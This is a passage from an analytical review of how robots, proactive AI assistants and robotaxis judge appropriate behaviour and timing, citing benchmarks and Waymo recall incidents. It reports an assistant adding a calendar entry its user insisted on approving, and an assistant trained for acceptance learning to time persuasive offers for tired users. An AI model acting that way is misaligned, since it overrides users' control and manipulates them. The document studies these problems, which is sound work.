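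In a trial at Delft University of Technology, 25 adults each talked to the Nao both with these rules and as a plain chatbot. They carried out five tasks. One was to put on a captain's hat, and the robot was supposed to respond by becoming deferential.

| What the robot should do | Right time | Wrong time | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greet the person | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| Defer to a captain | 25 | 11 | 0 |
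| Reassure someone sharing a secret | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| Discuss an object the person is looking at | 13 | 26 | 16 |
| Say goodbye | 16 | 3 | 9 |

Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad report an average success rate of 77%, but that figure leaves out false alarms. The robot performed one of these behaviours 145 times, and 49 of those, about a third, came at the wrong time. Some of these errors were caused by faulty rules. For example, the robot became deferential whenever it detected a captain's hat, even if the hat was still on the table.

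Participants nevertheless rated the robot with rules as more considerate, more appropriate and more enjoyable. According to the paper's abstract, they also trusted it more, but the questionnaires showed no significant difference in trust or in how well the robot seemed to understand social cues. The rules also made the robot livelier, since it started topics, followed people's gaze and moved more, and people may have liked that rather than how it followed norms.

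### When two norms conflict

A robot with rules for quiet and for obeying requests still needs a way to choose between them. Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), argue that robots need norm competence because human norms are partly inconsistent, so following a fixed list won't be enough. A robot needs to represent what is permitted, required or forbidden, recognise violations, plan within those limits and justify its choices to people. In the notation they use, a dilemma exists when

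$$O(A),\quad O(B),\quad \neg\Diamond(A\wedge B)$$

which means that *A* is obligatory, *B* is obligatory, and doing both is physically impossible.

In one example, a bedridden patient in severe pain asks a care robot for medication. The robot must relieve the pain, but it must also get a supervisor's permission before giving any medication, and its connection to the supervisor is down.

Scheutz and Malle consider a solution based on the principle that people are obliged to do only what they can do. By this reasoning, a robot that cannot reach the supervisor has no obligation to get permission, so it may also ignore the ban on acting without permission. The second step doesn't follow, because the robot can still comply with the ban by doing nothing. A ban that lapses whenever the supervisor is unreachable also gives little protection.

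Their other proposal seems more useful. They modified a robot's software so that each task comes with a list of forbidden actions. If a plan includes one, the software first looks for a permitted alternative. If there is none, it uses a separate moral reasoner, where one exists, to judge whether refusing would be worse than breaking the norm. It records any override, which the robot could later use to explain its behavior. The design leaves the hardest part to the moral reasoner, but many household conflicts would not reach it because the robot could do another chore or wait.

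Researchers disagree about what should happen to a norm that an agent sets aside because it conflicts with another. Oren and colleagues, quoted in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025), assume that the agent must drop it permanently. The 2025 paper looks for the most important set of norms that don't conflict, but it also aims to let an agent adopt norms that directly conflict. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), Kasenberg and Scheutz have the agent suspend the smallest set of norms, weighted by priority, for the shortest possible time. Suspension suits a home better, because Colin's request should count again once Ruth wakes up.

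### Ruth, Colin and the vacuum

The 2020 network would receive the number of people in the living room, the number on the sofa and their distances from the robot. None of its 29 inputs represents sleep or a request, so it would give vacuuming the same score if Ruth were sitting in the same place with a book and Colin had said nothing.

GRACE could take Ruth's sleep into account if somebody mentioned it, because one of its categories covers whether people are available. In a test scene with a person lying on a sofa, people scored vacuuming 2 and mopping 5. This suggests that mopping quietly now and vacuuming later would be a good compromise for Colin. But GRACE has no category for requests either, and EDD receives only a picture, which can't show what Colin said. A current model that takes in images and speech could represent the whole scene, though someone would still have to check its judgment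 against people's.

In a rule-based system, a designer would write one norm against noise in a room where someone is asleep and another requiring the robot to do chores on request. The two would conflict if someone asked the robot to vacuum that room. SONAR's designers chose rules that didn't conflict, so they would need to add a ranking. If quiet ranked higher, Scheutz and Malle's software would look for an alternative, such as vacuuming the kitchen.

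The robot must also answer Colin without waking Ruth. *Too Cool for School*, by Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, describes a planner for almost this situation. A hospital robot has to tell a boy that it is time for class, which it normally does by speaking. If his roommate is asleep, the planner labels the situation "silent", and the robot beeps and shows the message on its screen instead. In the trial with a real robot, the experimenter used a keyboard to enter that the roommate was asleep, so the trial tested the rule but not the robot's ability to detect sleep.

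Suspending norms for the shortest time can produce odd behavior. Suppose a designer gives quiet a priority of 3 and requests a priority of 1, and the robot multiplies each by the minutes of suspension and picks the option with the lower score. Vacuuming for 20 minutes scores 60. If Ruth will sleep for another 30 minutes, waiting scores 30, so the robot waits. If she will sleep for another 90 minutes, waiting scores 90, so the robot vacuums beside her. Most of the harm, though, comes from waking her, which takes only a minute. The designer could fix this by adding a single large penalty for waking her, but would have to notice the problem first.

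Colin may also have information that the robot lacks, such as that Ruth asked him to wake her at four. Asking him on the screen would therefore be better than relying on a predicted score or a ranking.

### Can anyone write appropriateness down?

Aristotle doubted that general rules could settle particular cases, and a robot vacuum illustrates why. A rule against noise near a sleeping person needs an exception for broken glass, another for a sleeper wearing earplugs, and perhaps another for someone who has overslept. Just 20 yes-or-no facts about a scene can combine in more than a million ways. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad say that writing rules by hand for every situation is not feasible.

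A defender of rules can reply that a robot doesn't need a separate rule for each combination. The rule about noise depends on two facts and covers hundreds of thousands of combinations, and priorities settle many cases where rules overlap. Rules can also allow for discretion. Ribino and Lodato describe a robot whose norms specify desirable actions, such as giving up a seat to an elderly person, and which may ignore a norm when nobody expects it to comply. But the robot then has to work out what people expect, and rules for that may be as hard to write as the original norm.

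Learning can also adjust what the words in a rule mean. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad simulated two societies in which a "high" distance averaged 2.5 metres and 3 metres respectively. SONAR quickly learned each society's meaning, even when it misread the type of situation 20% of the time. However, both societies had the same rules, and SONAR could not add new ones, such as an exception for someone wearing earplugs.

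Training on ratings avoids the need to state a rule, since people can judge a scene without being able to explain why. But designers still decide part of the answer when they choose the network's inputs. If the inputs don't include whether someone is asleep, the network can't learn to use that information, however many ratings of sleeping people it is trained on. It is also harder to find out why a trained network gave the scores it did. A robot with rules can tell Colin which norm stopped it. GRACE can generate a plausible explanation for a set of scores, but that explanation may not reflect how the scores were produced.

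Language models have learned many exceptions that no designer would think to list, but getting them to follow a particular household's norms is difficult. *RobotValues* (2026) tests vision-language models on about 8,000 household images with 59,000 candidate actions that favour different values. Several models put safety and accommodating people ahead of privacy. When instructed to prioritise a value that went against their defaults, models often failed more than 80% of the time. The models in LUDIUS, by contrast, sometimes followed reversed house rules, so the difficulty may depend on whether a household states a concrete rule or an abstract value.

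The objection therefore rules out a complete rulebook, but a short one could still work. A family could write down a few firm limits, such as never entering a bedroom at night, and let the robot use learned judgment for everything else. These limits would be easy to inspect and would need far fewer exceptions than a set of rules covering every chore.

### What averaging does to disagreement

Suppose four people rate vacuuming near Ruth as 1, 1, 5 and 5. The average is 3, the same as if all four had rated it 3. A robot trained on the average would treat the action as harmless, even though people disagree sharply about it.

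Averaging people's ratings also makes systems look more accurate. If individual ratings vary around a scene's true average with a standard deviation of 1, a perfect prediction of that average has an error of 1.0 against one person's rating, 0.58 against the average of three ratings and 0.26 against the average of 15. GRACE predicts individuals' scores, EDD predicts averages of about three, and the 2020 network predicts an average score for scenes with about 15 ratings. Their respective errors of 1.10, 0.78 and 0.48 are therefore weak evidence of which system is best.

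Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, predict each person's own score instead, using a method from film and shopping recommendations. StARS learns a list of numbers for each person *u*, each scene *i* and each action *a*. In its basic form, the predicted score is

$$\hat{y}_{u,i,a} = b + b_u + b_i + \sum_k p_{u,k}\,q_{i,k}\,r_{a,k}$$

where the *b* terms account for the overall average, generous or harsh raters, and scenes that score high or low in general. Suppose one of the learned dimensions happens to reflect noise. A scene with a sleeper has *q* = 1, and vacuuming has *r* = −1. If the *b* terms add up to 4, someone who minds noise a lot (*p* = 2) gets a predicted score of 2, while someone who hardly minds it (*p* = 0.2) gets 3.8. The full system also uses features of the scene, which helps when there are few ratings. Ozbey and colleagues report consistent improvements on MannersDB+,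 which has ratings from 444 people, and on a dataset about robot navigation.

Like An and colleagues' home assistant, a shared robot would still need a rule for what to do when Ruth gives a score of 1 and Colin gives a 5. Ruth's score may deserve more weight because she hears most of the noise, but a simple average would count both scores equally.

People can disagree about the best action and still accept the same one. In *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 100 people judge what a companion robot should do in 210 written home scenarios. On average, the most popular action in a scenario was the first choice of only 51.5% of people. But in one scenario about a robot with a low battery, 12 of 17 people considered it appropriate for the robot to keep someone company quietly, although only one preferred it. GPT-5.6 Sol, voting under 16 personas, matched people's first choices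 41.0% of the time but picked something they had marked as inappropriate only 11.7% of the time. Avoiding unwelcome actions is therefore much easier for a robot than guessing everyone's favourite.

Language models are a poor substitute for human raters in this task because their answers vary too little. With samples of equal size, people gave an average of 4.68 different first choices per scenario, while the seven models gave between 2.06 and 3.46. Training on the models' answers would make households seem more alike than they are.

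One person's answers can vary too. Xu and colleagues repeated one scenario for each participant, and only 43 of 99 made the same first choice again. Some may have been inattentive, and others may have liked several options equally. A robot should therefore not treat a single answer as a lasting preference.

### Whose culture the ratings represent

The raters for MANNERS-DB all spoke English, and those for InterSocialBench answered in Chinese. Because the two groups judged different scenes in different ways, comparing their answers would not show how the cultures differ. Researchers could make a useful comparison by showing the same scenes to people in several countries and asking about the same actions. They would also need many people in each country, so that the answers of a few unusual raters are not mistaken for a national custom.

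SONAR's simulated societies don't fill this gap, because the researchers invented most of the differences between them. The participants in its live trial were mostly researchers and doctoral students at one Dutch university. Of them, 72% agreed that a companion robot should be aware of its cultural context, but a designer can't learn from this which customs the robot should follow.

Even good data about a country would give a robot only a starting point. MANNERS-DB covers some of the factors in the FASA model, namely the action and much of the situation, but not the relationships between the people or what is customary in their home. The network would therefore give the same score whether the person on the sofa was a resident or a guest. Views on vacuuming beside someone who is asleep may also vary more between households in one country than between national averages.

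### Rating a picture and living with a robot

Someone who rates a picture of a robot vacuum beside a sofa has to imagine the noise and can move on after a few seconds. Someone living with the robot would hear it for 20 minutes, perhaps every afternoon. A rater who finds one run acceptable may underestimate how annoying the tenth would be.

Living with a robot can also make people more tolerant. *Mind Your Manners!* cites research in which people preferred a new robot to keep its distance and let it come closer only after some interaction. A robot that relies on ratings from people unfamiliar with robots might therefore be too cautious after a few months. The datasets can't show which effect is stronger, because none of them tracks the same people as they get used to a robot.

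A still picture also leaves out the option of acting later. Doğan and colleagues point out that a robot may know not to vacuum during a party but still be unsure whether to do it before the guests come or after they leave. A low score for vacuuming during the party doesn't show which is better. Raters would have to weigh having a clean floor when the guests arrive against leaving whoever is at home undisturbed that afternoon.

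Households could rate the robot's actions once they had experienced the noise and the result. The robot could collect these ratings weekly to avoid constant questions. It would also have to ask about some of the times it held back, because otherwise residents would have no way to report that it should have cleaned a dirty floor.

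## AI assistants that speak up unprompted

Some software assistants decide for themselves when to step in. They follow a conversation, a screen, or the surroundings of someone wearing smart glasses. People can go through the record of a group chat or a day of computer work and mark when an assistant should have spoken, which they can't do with a still picture of a robot.

### Asking the people who were in the chat

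Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, introduced PITCH, a benchmark that tests timing by keeping what the assistant would say fixed. They recruited 89 people, many from universities, for unscripted typed chats in groups of two to four. Each group chatted for 15 to 25 minutes about a research topic or a plan for a trip or event. Participants then reread the chat and wrote factual messages that could have helped, such as how long a train takes or where to eat cheaply. For each message, every group member marked the best turn and the first and last acceptable turns, or said that it should not appear at all. They then saw each other's choices and could change their own.

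The result is 35 conversations with 2,194 turns, 384 messages and 1,091 judgments. Outsiders could not easily make these judgments, because a transcript doesn't show when the speakers would have welcomed information that nobody gave them.

Participants agreed more about which turns were acceptable than about which was best. For 77% of messages, at least one turn was acceptable to everyone, but the whole group chose the same best turn for only 30%. The median gap between the earliest and latest choices was two turns, though it was 19 or more for about a tenth of messages. People tended to agree when a message answered something specific, such as a question about a bus fare. A snack suggestion, by contrast, could fit when food first came up or when the group returned to it much later. Averaging those two turns might put the suggestion in the middle of another topic.

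Seeing other people's choices also increased agreement. Two members picked the same turn as best 31% of the time beforehand and 41% afterwards, so some of the final agreement may reflect people deferring to each other.

PITCH is a weaker test of whether to speak at all. People wrote the messages because they thought them useful, and only 44 of the 1,091 judgments were rejections. A real assistant would probably generate many messages that are less useful, so silence would be the right choice more often.

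### Why models speak too early

Wang and colleagues tested 15 models in 28 configurations. In the most realistic version, a model receives the conversation one turn at a time and decides at each turn whether to insert the message, and its first yes is final. In an easier version, it can see five more turns before deciding, and in the easiest, it reads the whole conversation and picks a turn. The researchers also gave the realistic version to people recruited online, who had not been in the chats.

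| Who decided, and what they could see | Someone's best turn | Within someone's acceptable range | Within everyone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, one turn at a time | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Models, with five turns of lookahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Outsiders, one turn at a time | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Random choice of turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

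The last column covers only the 296 messages for which the group had an acceptable turn in common.

When models decided live, nearly all their errors were speaking too early. They inserted 46.4% of messages before any participant's acceptable range began and 1.0% after every participant's had ended. On average, they spoke 27% of the way through a conversation, whereas participants placed messages about halfway through.

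The models' reasoning suggests why. Another language model classified the reasons that 13 of them gave for speaking. In 92.8% of cases the reason was that the message was relevant, and in only 0.14% did the model consider waiting. But a message can be relevant before it is useful. Hotel prices are relevant while a group is choosing dates, but more useful once it starts choosing a hotel. If *v* is the value of a message and *q* the probability that the better moment will come, the assistant should speak now only if

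$$v_{\text{now}} > q \times v_{\text{later}}$$

Suppose the hotel prices are worth 0.5 now, 1 during the hotel discussion, and nothing if that discussion never happens. The assistant should then wait if the discussion is more than 50% likely.

Having to decide at every turn also makes early errors more likely. Suppose the acceptable range starts at turn 25, and a model wrongly chooses to speak at 3% of the turns before that. If its errors are independent, it has a 52% chance of speaking too early. A live assistant has the same problem, since it can't take back a message that people have read.

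The fall from 57.8% to 19.0% therefore has two possible causes. A model that reads the whole conversation can use later turns, and it also has to compare turns instead of answering yes or no at each one. Five turns of lookahead helped only slightly, which could mean that the comparison matters more or that five turns are too few. Asking the model at each turn whether a better moment is likely to come would help separate the two explanations.

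Wang and colleagues also conclude that models do worse than lay people at deciding live, but the evidence for this is weak. The models' 19.0% is an average that includes poor performers. The best configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, reached 32.8%, and the lay people's 4.7-point lead over it could be due to chance whether they made 192 placements or 331 (the paper gives both numbers). The researchers also excluded lay people who simply chose the first available turns, which probably made people look less premature than they were.

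All these scores come from finished conversations. In a live chat, the hotel message would change what people said next, and they might be less patient with a second message.

### Predicting when someone will ask for help

In *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 500 hours of ordinary computer work, mostly by students, taking a screenshot every second. Their benchmark has separate tests for whether a model can identify when to help and how to help.

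The benchmark counts a moment as right for help if the person turned to an AI tool at that point. This reflects what people actually did, but the moments when they ask for help may differ from those when they would welcome an offer. Someone who didn't realise an assistant could help would never have asked, so the benchmark would treat an offer as a mistake. Yet an unprompted offer may be most useful then, since a person who is about to type a question saves only a few seconds if the assistant speaks first.

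Without extra training, the best model was right about timing 64.4% of the time, in a test where about half the moments called for an offer of help. Most models offered help too readily. GPT-4o-mini offered it at 96% of the moments when people sought help, but only 53% of its offers came at such moments. The best F1 score was 71.3, while an assistant that always offered help would score about 66.7. Choosing the right kind of help was harder, with a best score of 38%.

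These are old models, and training on real behaviour improved even a small one. Training on 741 real examples raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 57.3% to 74.0%, while the same number of examples written by a language model raised it only to 62.1%.

Synthetic examples may fall short partly because people's requests come in bursts. Tang and colleagues measure this with

$$B = \frac{\sigma-\mu}{\sigma+\mu}$$

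where μ is the average gap between requests and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Requests that arrive at random at a steady rate give a *B* of about 0. The students' requests gave 0.787, which means that σ was more than eight times μ. When a language model decided at the same candidate moments whether to ask for help, *B* was only 0.166. An assistant trained on such data might not learn that one request often means another will follow soon.

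### Silence as an action

A chatbot normally answers every message, which would be disruptive in a group. *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that, at each turn, either stays silent or sends the group a short message. It first checks for eight kinds of breakdown, such as a forgotten budget, a discussion that goes in circles or one person dominating. If it finds none, or if people are already dealing with the problem, it stays silent. Otherwise it follows instructions for that kind of breakdown, for example by reminding the group of the budget.

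The researchers tested this on 3,244 turns from software discussions, meetings and synthetic chats, half of them labelled as turns where an assistant should stay silent. On that half, GPT-5.4 replied every time as an ordinary chatbot and 39% of the time with ProACT. But the chatbot was only told to produce the next reply, so the comparison doesn't show whether looking for eight kinds of breakdown works better than telling a chatbot that it may stay silent.

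### Language models as judges of timing

Language models also produced most of ProACT's labels, and two doctoral students reviewed the unclear cases. Another model, GPT-5.4 Nano, then judged the results. It was lenient about both speaking and silence, accepting 65% of the ordinary chatbot's replies on turns labelled for silence and 84% of ProACT's silences on turns labelled for speaking. It rated ProACT's behaviour as appropriate on 89.6% of the turns labelled for silence, although ProACT matched the labels on about 61% of them. The published figures imply that ProACT matched the labels on roughly 70% of the turns labelled for speaking.

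Yang and colleagues argue that many of the apparent misses were acceptable because people were already solving the problem. They may be right, but neither the labels nor the judge's verdicts came from anyone in the conversations. PITCH is stronger on this point because its participants judged messages for their own chats.

Language models used as judges can also fail to notice when an assistant goes further than its user allowed. In simulations from *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), language models' trust ratings of an assistant mostly followed how well it did its tasks. Thirty people who read similar scenarios cared more about permission. In one scenario, a user insists on approving every calendar entry, and the assistant later adds a correct entry without asking. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an assistant went from respecting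 such wishes to ignoring them, but rose by only 1.27 when it went from ignoring them to respecting them.

Developers will keep using model judges because these can score thousands of cases cheaply. They should at least compare the judges' scores with those of people who would receive the help, separately for cases where the assistant speaks and cases where it stays silent.

### Deciding without a language model

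An assistant that consults a language model about every decision uses computing power even when it stays silent. One desktop demonstration checks the user's activity every 15 seconds. Liu and colleagues built a much smaller controller to make these decisions.

The controller represents computer activity as a network in which each event, file, application and web page is a node. If someone edits the same script five times, all five events connect to one node, whereas a language model would have to work out from five descriptions that they concern the same script. The controller passes information along these connections in three rounds, then scores whether to help and ranks the files and pages the help should concern. A language model writes a suggestion only if the score is high enough.

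| What decides | Ranking accuracy | Time per event on a server | Time per event on a laptop | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network controller | 0.74 | 11 ms | 14 ms | 0.2 GB |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.67 | 40 ms | 162 ms | 1.5 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 79 ms | 1,157 ms | 16 GB |

Ranking accuracy is the probability that an event where the user needed help scores higher than one where the user didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. The smaller model was faster and more accurate, which suggests that an assistant doesn't need a language model to decide when to act. However, the comparison did not include a leading language model.

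The controller also improved the suggestions of all 14 language models paired with it, raising F1 by an average of 16.7 points. Timing accounted for little of this gain. When the language models kept the ranked files but made a suggestion at every event, F1 was 3.2 points lower. Replacing the ranked files with random ones lowered F1 by 8.6 points. The benchmark may understate the value of timing, though, because silence was the only acceptable response at just 14% of events.

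The controller's scores are also unreliable as probabilities. Their average squared error was 0.308, which is worse than the 0.25 that always answering 0.5 would give. A designer would need to recalibrate the scores before using them in a rule like Horvitz's.

### Glasses that follow the wearer

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *ProAgent*, an assistant that uses smart glasses and a phone to offer help such as bus times and price comparisons. Motion and location sensors run all the time. The camera takes a picture once a minute, or every five seconds when the wearer is moving or near somewhere like a shop. A vision-language model decides whether to help and whether the camera should stay at the faster rate.

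Before showing a message, the system checks whether the same details stay in view from one frame to the next. If they do, the wearer is probably looking at something rather than walking past it. The system also drops messages that resemble recent ones. Without these checks, it showed nearly twice as many messages, yet its F1 barely changed, so F1 alone gives little reason to include them.

Twenty people, with an average age of 24, recorded 92 hours of daily life and marked when they would have accepted help. The acceptable periods lasted 2.8 minutes on average, which leaves far more room for error in timing than spoken turn-taking does. The same people then rated the help that ProAgent generated from recorded situations. More than 85% agreed that the timing was appropriate, and the rest were neutral. Three quarters said it did not feel intrusive, and 85% were willing to use it in daily life.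 These ratings are encouraging, but most participants had never used such an assistant, and they were rating help based on recordings rather than help that interrupted a real shopping trip.

In their comments, several participants liked that ProAgent rarely interrupted them while they were just browsing but offered information when they showed interest in a product. Some competing systems reacted to subway advertisements while people were looking at their phones. Participants also disliked systems that asked whether they needed help, and preferred to see the arrival time or discount immediately. Asking first is not always less intrusive than acting, because when the help is a single line of text, reading the question takes about as much effort as reading the answer.

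### Using a short wait

People waiting for an AI agent to finish a task often have a minute or two with little to do. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces Sidecar, a panel next to the agent's chat that uses these waits to suggest ideas and point out choices the agent has made on the user's behalf. Sidecar makes more suggestions as the wait gets longer and holds new ones back while the user is typing.

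Sixteen people from a technology company did one task with Sidecar and one without. The waits lasted a little over a minute either way. With Sidecar, people spent 13% of the waiting time in other browser tabs, versus 35% without it, and felt their attention was less fragmented. They opened 40% of the 112 suggestions and dismissed only five, since the rest were easy to ignore. But their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7.

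LookOut's threshold probability is lower when the user is idle and higher when they are absorbed in work. If idleness reduces the harm of a false alarm from 0.4 to 0.1, the threshold falls from 40% to 14%. The Sidecar experiment supports this only indirectly, because it did not compare the same suggestions at idle and busy moments. People who are waiting are also not always free. One participant described a loop in which a new suggestion arrived while they were still thinking about the last one.

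Longer breaks may be better still. In the study by Oh and colleagues, people accepted correct help that competed with their current work only 27% of the time. They accepted help prepared overnight 98% of the time, even though they would have to correct it in the morning. Even when help needed only ten minutes of review and conflicted with nothing, 64% preferred to receive it later. These answers were about written scenarios, but they suggest that an assistant should often do the work now and mention it later.

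### Better timing needs more observation

These systems choose better moments to speak when they have more information about the user. Removing ProAgent's record of recent situations lowered its F1 by 21.2%, and removing information about the wearer's preferences lowered it by 15.1%. On ProAgentBench, timing improved gradually as the activity history given to models grew from ten seconds to ten minutes. Someone who wants fewer badly timed interruptions may therefore have to accept more monitoring.

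Much of this monitoring also captures other people. A screenshot of an email shows what the sender wrote, and ProAgent transcribes nearby speech, including that of friends who never agreed to it. Everyone in PITCH consented to the release of their chat, but a workplace assistant might join a chat because one manager switched it on. Yang and colleagues suggest that ProAgent could use lights or sounds to show bystanders when it is sensing, but bystanders who object would still have to leave to avoid it.

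Processing data on the device protects privacy most while the assistant stays silent. Liu and colleagues' controller is small enough to run on a laptop, so it can monitor activity without sending the data anywhere. But when the controller triggers a suggestion, a language model receives the recent activity history and up to 20 names of files, pages and other items. If that model runs on a company's servers, a single suggestion can reveal to the company what the person was doing beforehand. Running the language model on the device would avoid this, although an employer with access to the laptop might still be able to read the record.

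A system that uses coarser signals collects less data. At its slower rate, ProAgent's camera takes 60 pictures an hour, compared with 3,600 for a system that takes one every second. However, its designers chose the always-on sensors to save power, and a sensor that uses little power can still collect very private information. Location can reveal a visit to a clinic, and audio can reveal what someone said there. A designer concerned with privacy might keep the motion sensor and drop speech.

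To filter out sensitive material, Tang and colleagues excluded applications such as banking and medical software from ProAgentBench, screened the screenshots automatically and let participants delete any of them. They acknowledge that this may bias the data towards less sensitive work. If so, an assistant trained on it would see few examples of the moments when people most want to be left alone.

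Quiet periods set by the user, such as "no suggestions before noon", require a clock but no sensing. Pu and colleagues propose letting people write their own rules about when suggestions appear, and letting the system propose changes based on behaviour but not apply them without asking. A fixed quiet period blocks useful messages along with bad ones, so people may want exceptions for emergencies. It protects privacy only if the assistant stops recording as well as speaking. Quiet periods that stop both seem the best starting point, since they are easy to understand and protect bystanders. During the rest of the day, local processing and coarser signals can limit what the assistant reveals and collects.

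### Whose interest the timing serves

A provider that profits from attention has a reason to interrupt more often than its users would like. Let *L* be what a person loses from an unwanted suggestion and *G* what they gain from a wanted one. If the provider earns *g* from every suggestion, wanted or not, and counts this as a benefit, the threshold probability becomes

$$p^* = \frac{(L-g)}{(L-g)+(G+g)} = \frac{L-g}{L+G}$$

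With LookOut's values of 0.4 for *L* and 0.6 for *G*, the threshold is 40% when *g* is 0 and 20% when *g* is 0.2. Once *g* reaches 0.4, the provider does best by making every suggestion. Better sensing would not fix this, because even an assistant that perfectly estimated what people want could still interrupt them too often.

Users can notice extra interruptions, but it is harder to notice if a provider makes the same number of suggestions and times them for when people are easiest to persuade, such as offering a purchase late at night when they are tired. A system trained to get its suggestions accepted could learn to do this without anyone intending it, and its rising acceptance rate would look like better timing.

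None of these studies tested an assistant funded by advertising, so they don't show how often this happens. But the two interests can be hard to tell apart. Some of ProAgent's participants found its price comparisons promotional, even though it was a research prototype. People appreciated that Sidecar kept them from drifting to other tabs, but a company that sells attention would want the same result. Yang and colleagues, who built ProACT, warn that an assistant in a group could steer people towards goals they never endorsed by presenting evidence selectively or suppressing dissent.

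Providers can reply that bad timing drives users away. Oh and colleagues found a sharp loss of trust, which supports this, but it followed obvious violations. People are much less likely to notice that an offer came when they were tired. They may also put up with a pushy assistant if switching would mean losing everything it has learned about them.

Yang and colleagues recommend that group assistants keep logs and let users challenge or disable interventions. The logs would be more useful if they included the threshold used to decide whether to send each message, because an auditor could then compare that threshold with how much users say they mind being interrupted. A provider could also withhold a random share of its shopping suggestions and later ask people how satisfied they were with the assistant and with what they had bought. If people who received fewer suggestions were just as satisfied,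 those suggestions were probably serving the provider.

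## Robotaxis and delivery robots in public streets

At an emergency scene, it can be dangerous to pass a slow vehicle or to stop when the situation ahead is unclear, although drivers are usually allowed to do both. The slow vehicle may be a patrol car deliberately holding traffic back, and a stopped car may block an ambulance's only way through. A robotaxi that misjudges what is happening on a street can endanger people other than its passengers, whereas an assistant that interrupts at a bad moment mostly bothers its own user.

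Most of the public evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which is by far the leading operator in the United States.

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco to clear debris from the road. In a traffic break, patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can pass and a gap opens ahead of them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes encountering a traffic break for the first time without knowing what it was. Hogan slowed down anyway, reasoning that officers swerving with their lights on probably didn't want drivers to speed past them.

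A driverless Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol (CHP) cruisers during a traffic break. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes a video, filmed by passengers in another vehicle, in which an officer steers a cruiser into the Waymo's path. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes the car edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating before the officers closed it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the car sped past stopped traffic and at one point had its turn signal on. These accounts may describe different moments. The CHP confirmed that several officers used their cruisers to block the Waymo, and that it then stayed back with the other traffic.

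The turn signal suggests an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre, which would have been fine behind a slow truck. But anyone clearing debris was relying on the road behind them being empty, and a car that got through at 60 miles an hour would cover a mile in a minute.

The video doesn't show why the car did this. The car may have failed to recognise the patrol cars, or recognised them but treated them as slow vehicles. It may also have detected that police were controlling the traffic but given more weight to something else. Each fault would need a different repair. Waymo had not answered NBC Bay Area's questions when the station ran its story, and the CHP said it had not communicated with the company about the incident.

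### When one rule overrides another

Waymo has explained some other failures in recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In two of them, the software gave too much weight to a usually sensible aim.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights went off. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After it changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour in August 2025, some calculated that they were blocking the school bus by waiting for it. Moving out of a bus's way is considerate on most streets, but these buses had stopped so that children could get on or off.

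Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and changed the software in November 2025 to prioritize staying stopped. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that its cars had improved significantly and had received no citations since March 2026.

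The second conflict arose on freeways. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Only the first is a bad trade-off, since a car that doesn't recognise a closure can't weigh it against other hazards. Waymo's update addressed both faults by improving recognition of construction zones, giving them higher priority and slowing cars down when they detected that they might be in one.

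On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One was for vehicles driving into closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) counts eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed.

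The other recall followed a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies, citing Waymo's filing, reports that an officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then hid the officer for a moment, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A human driver would normally assume that the order to stop still applied while the officer was out of sight. In The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo says it finished updating its cars to address this on 6 November, the day of the traffic break. But that update was for intersections, which are a different problem from a moving line of patrol cars on a freeway.

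None of these recalls explains what happened on Interstate 280, but they show that a Waymo can detect what matters in a scene and still act wrongly because it gives priority to something else. Better sensors would therefore not necessarily have kept the car behind the patrol cars.

### A police standoff and a power cut

At about 3:40 a.m. on 28 November 2025, a Waymo carrying a passenger drove through an arrest in downtown Los Angeles. Some reports date the drive to December, when a bystander's video of it spread. Police1's *Bystander video shows Waymo obliviously driving through LAPD standoff* describes the car turning left near several cruisers with their lights and sirens on. It passed a white truck whose driver lay face down in the street while officers pointed guns at him. Officers shouted directions at the car, which seemed to slow and signal a right turn as it continued through the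 intersection.

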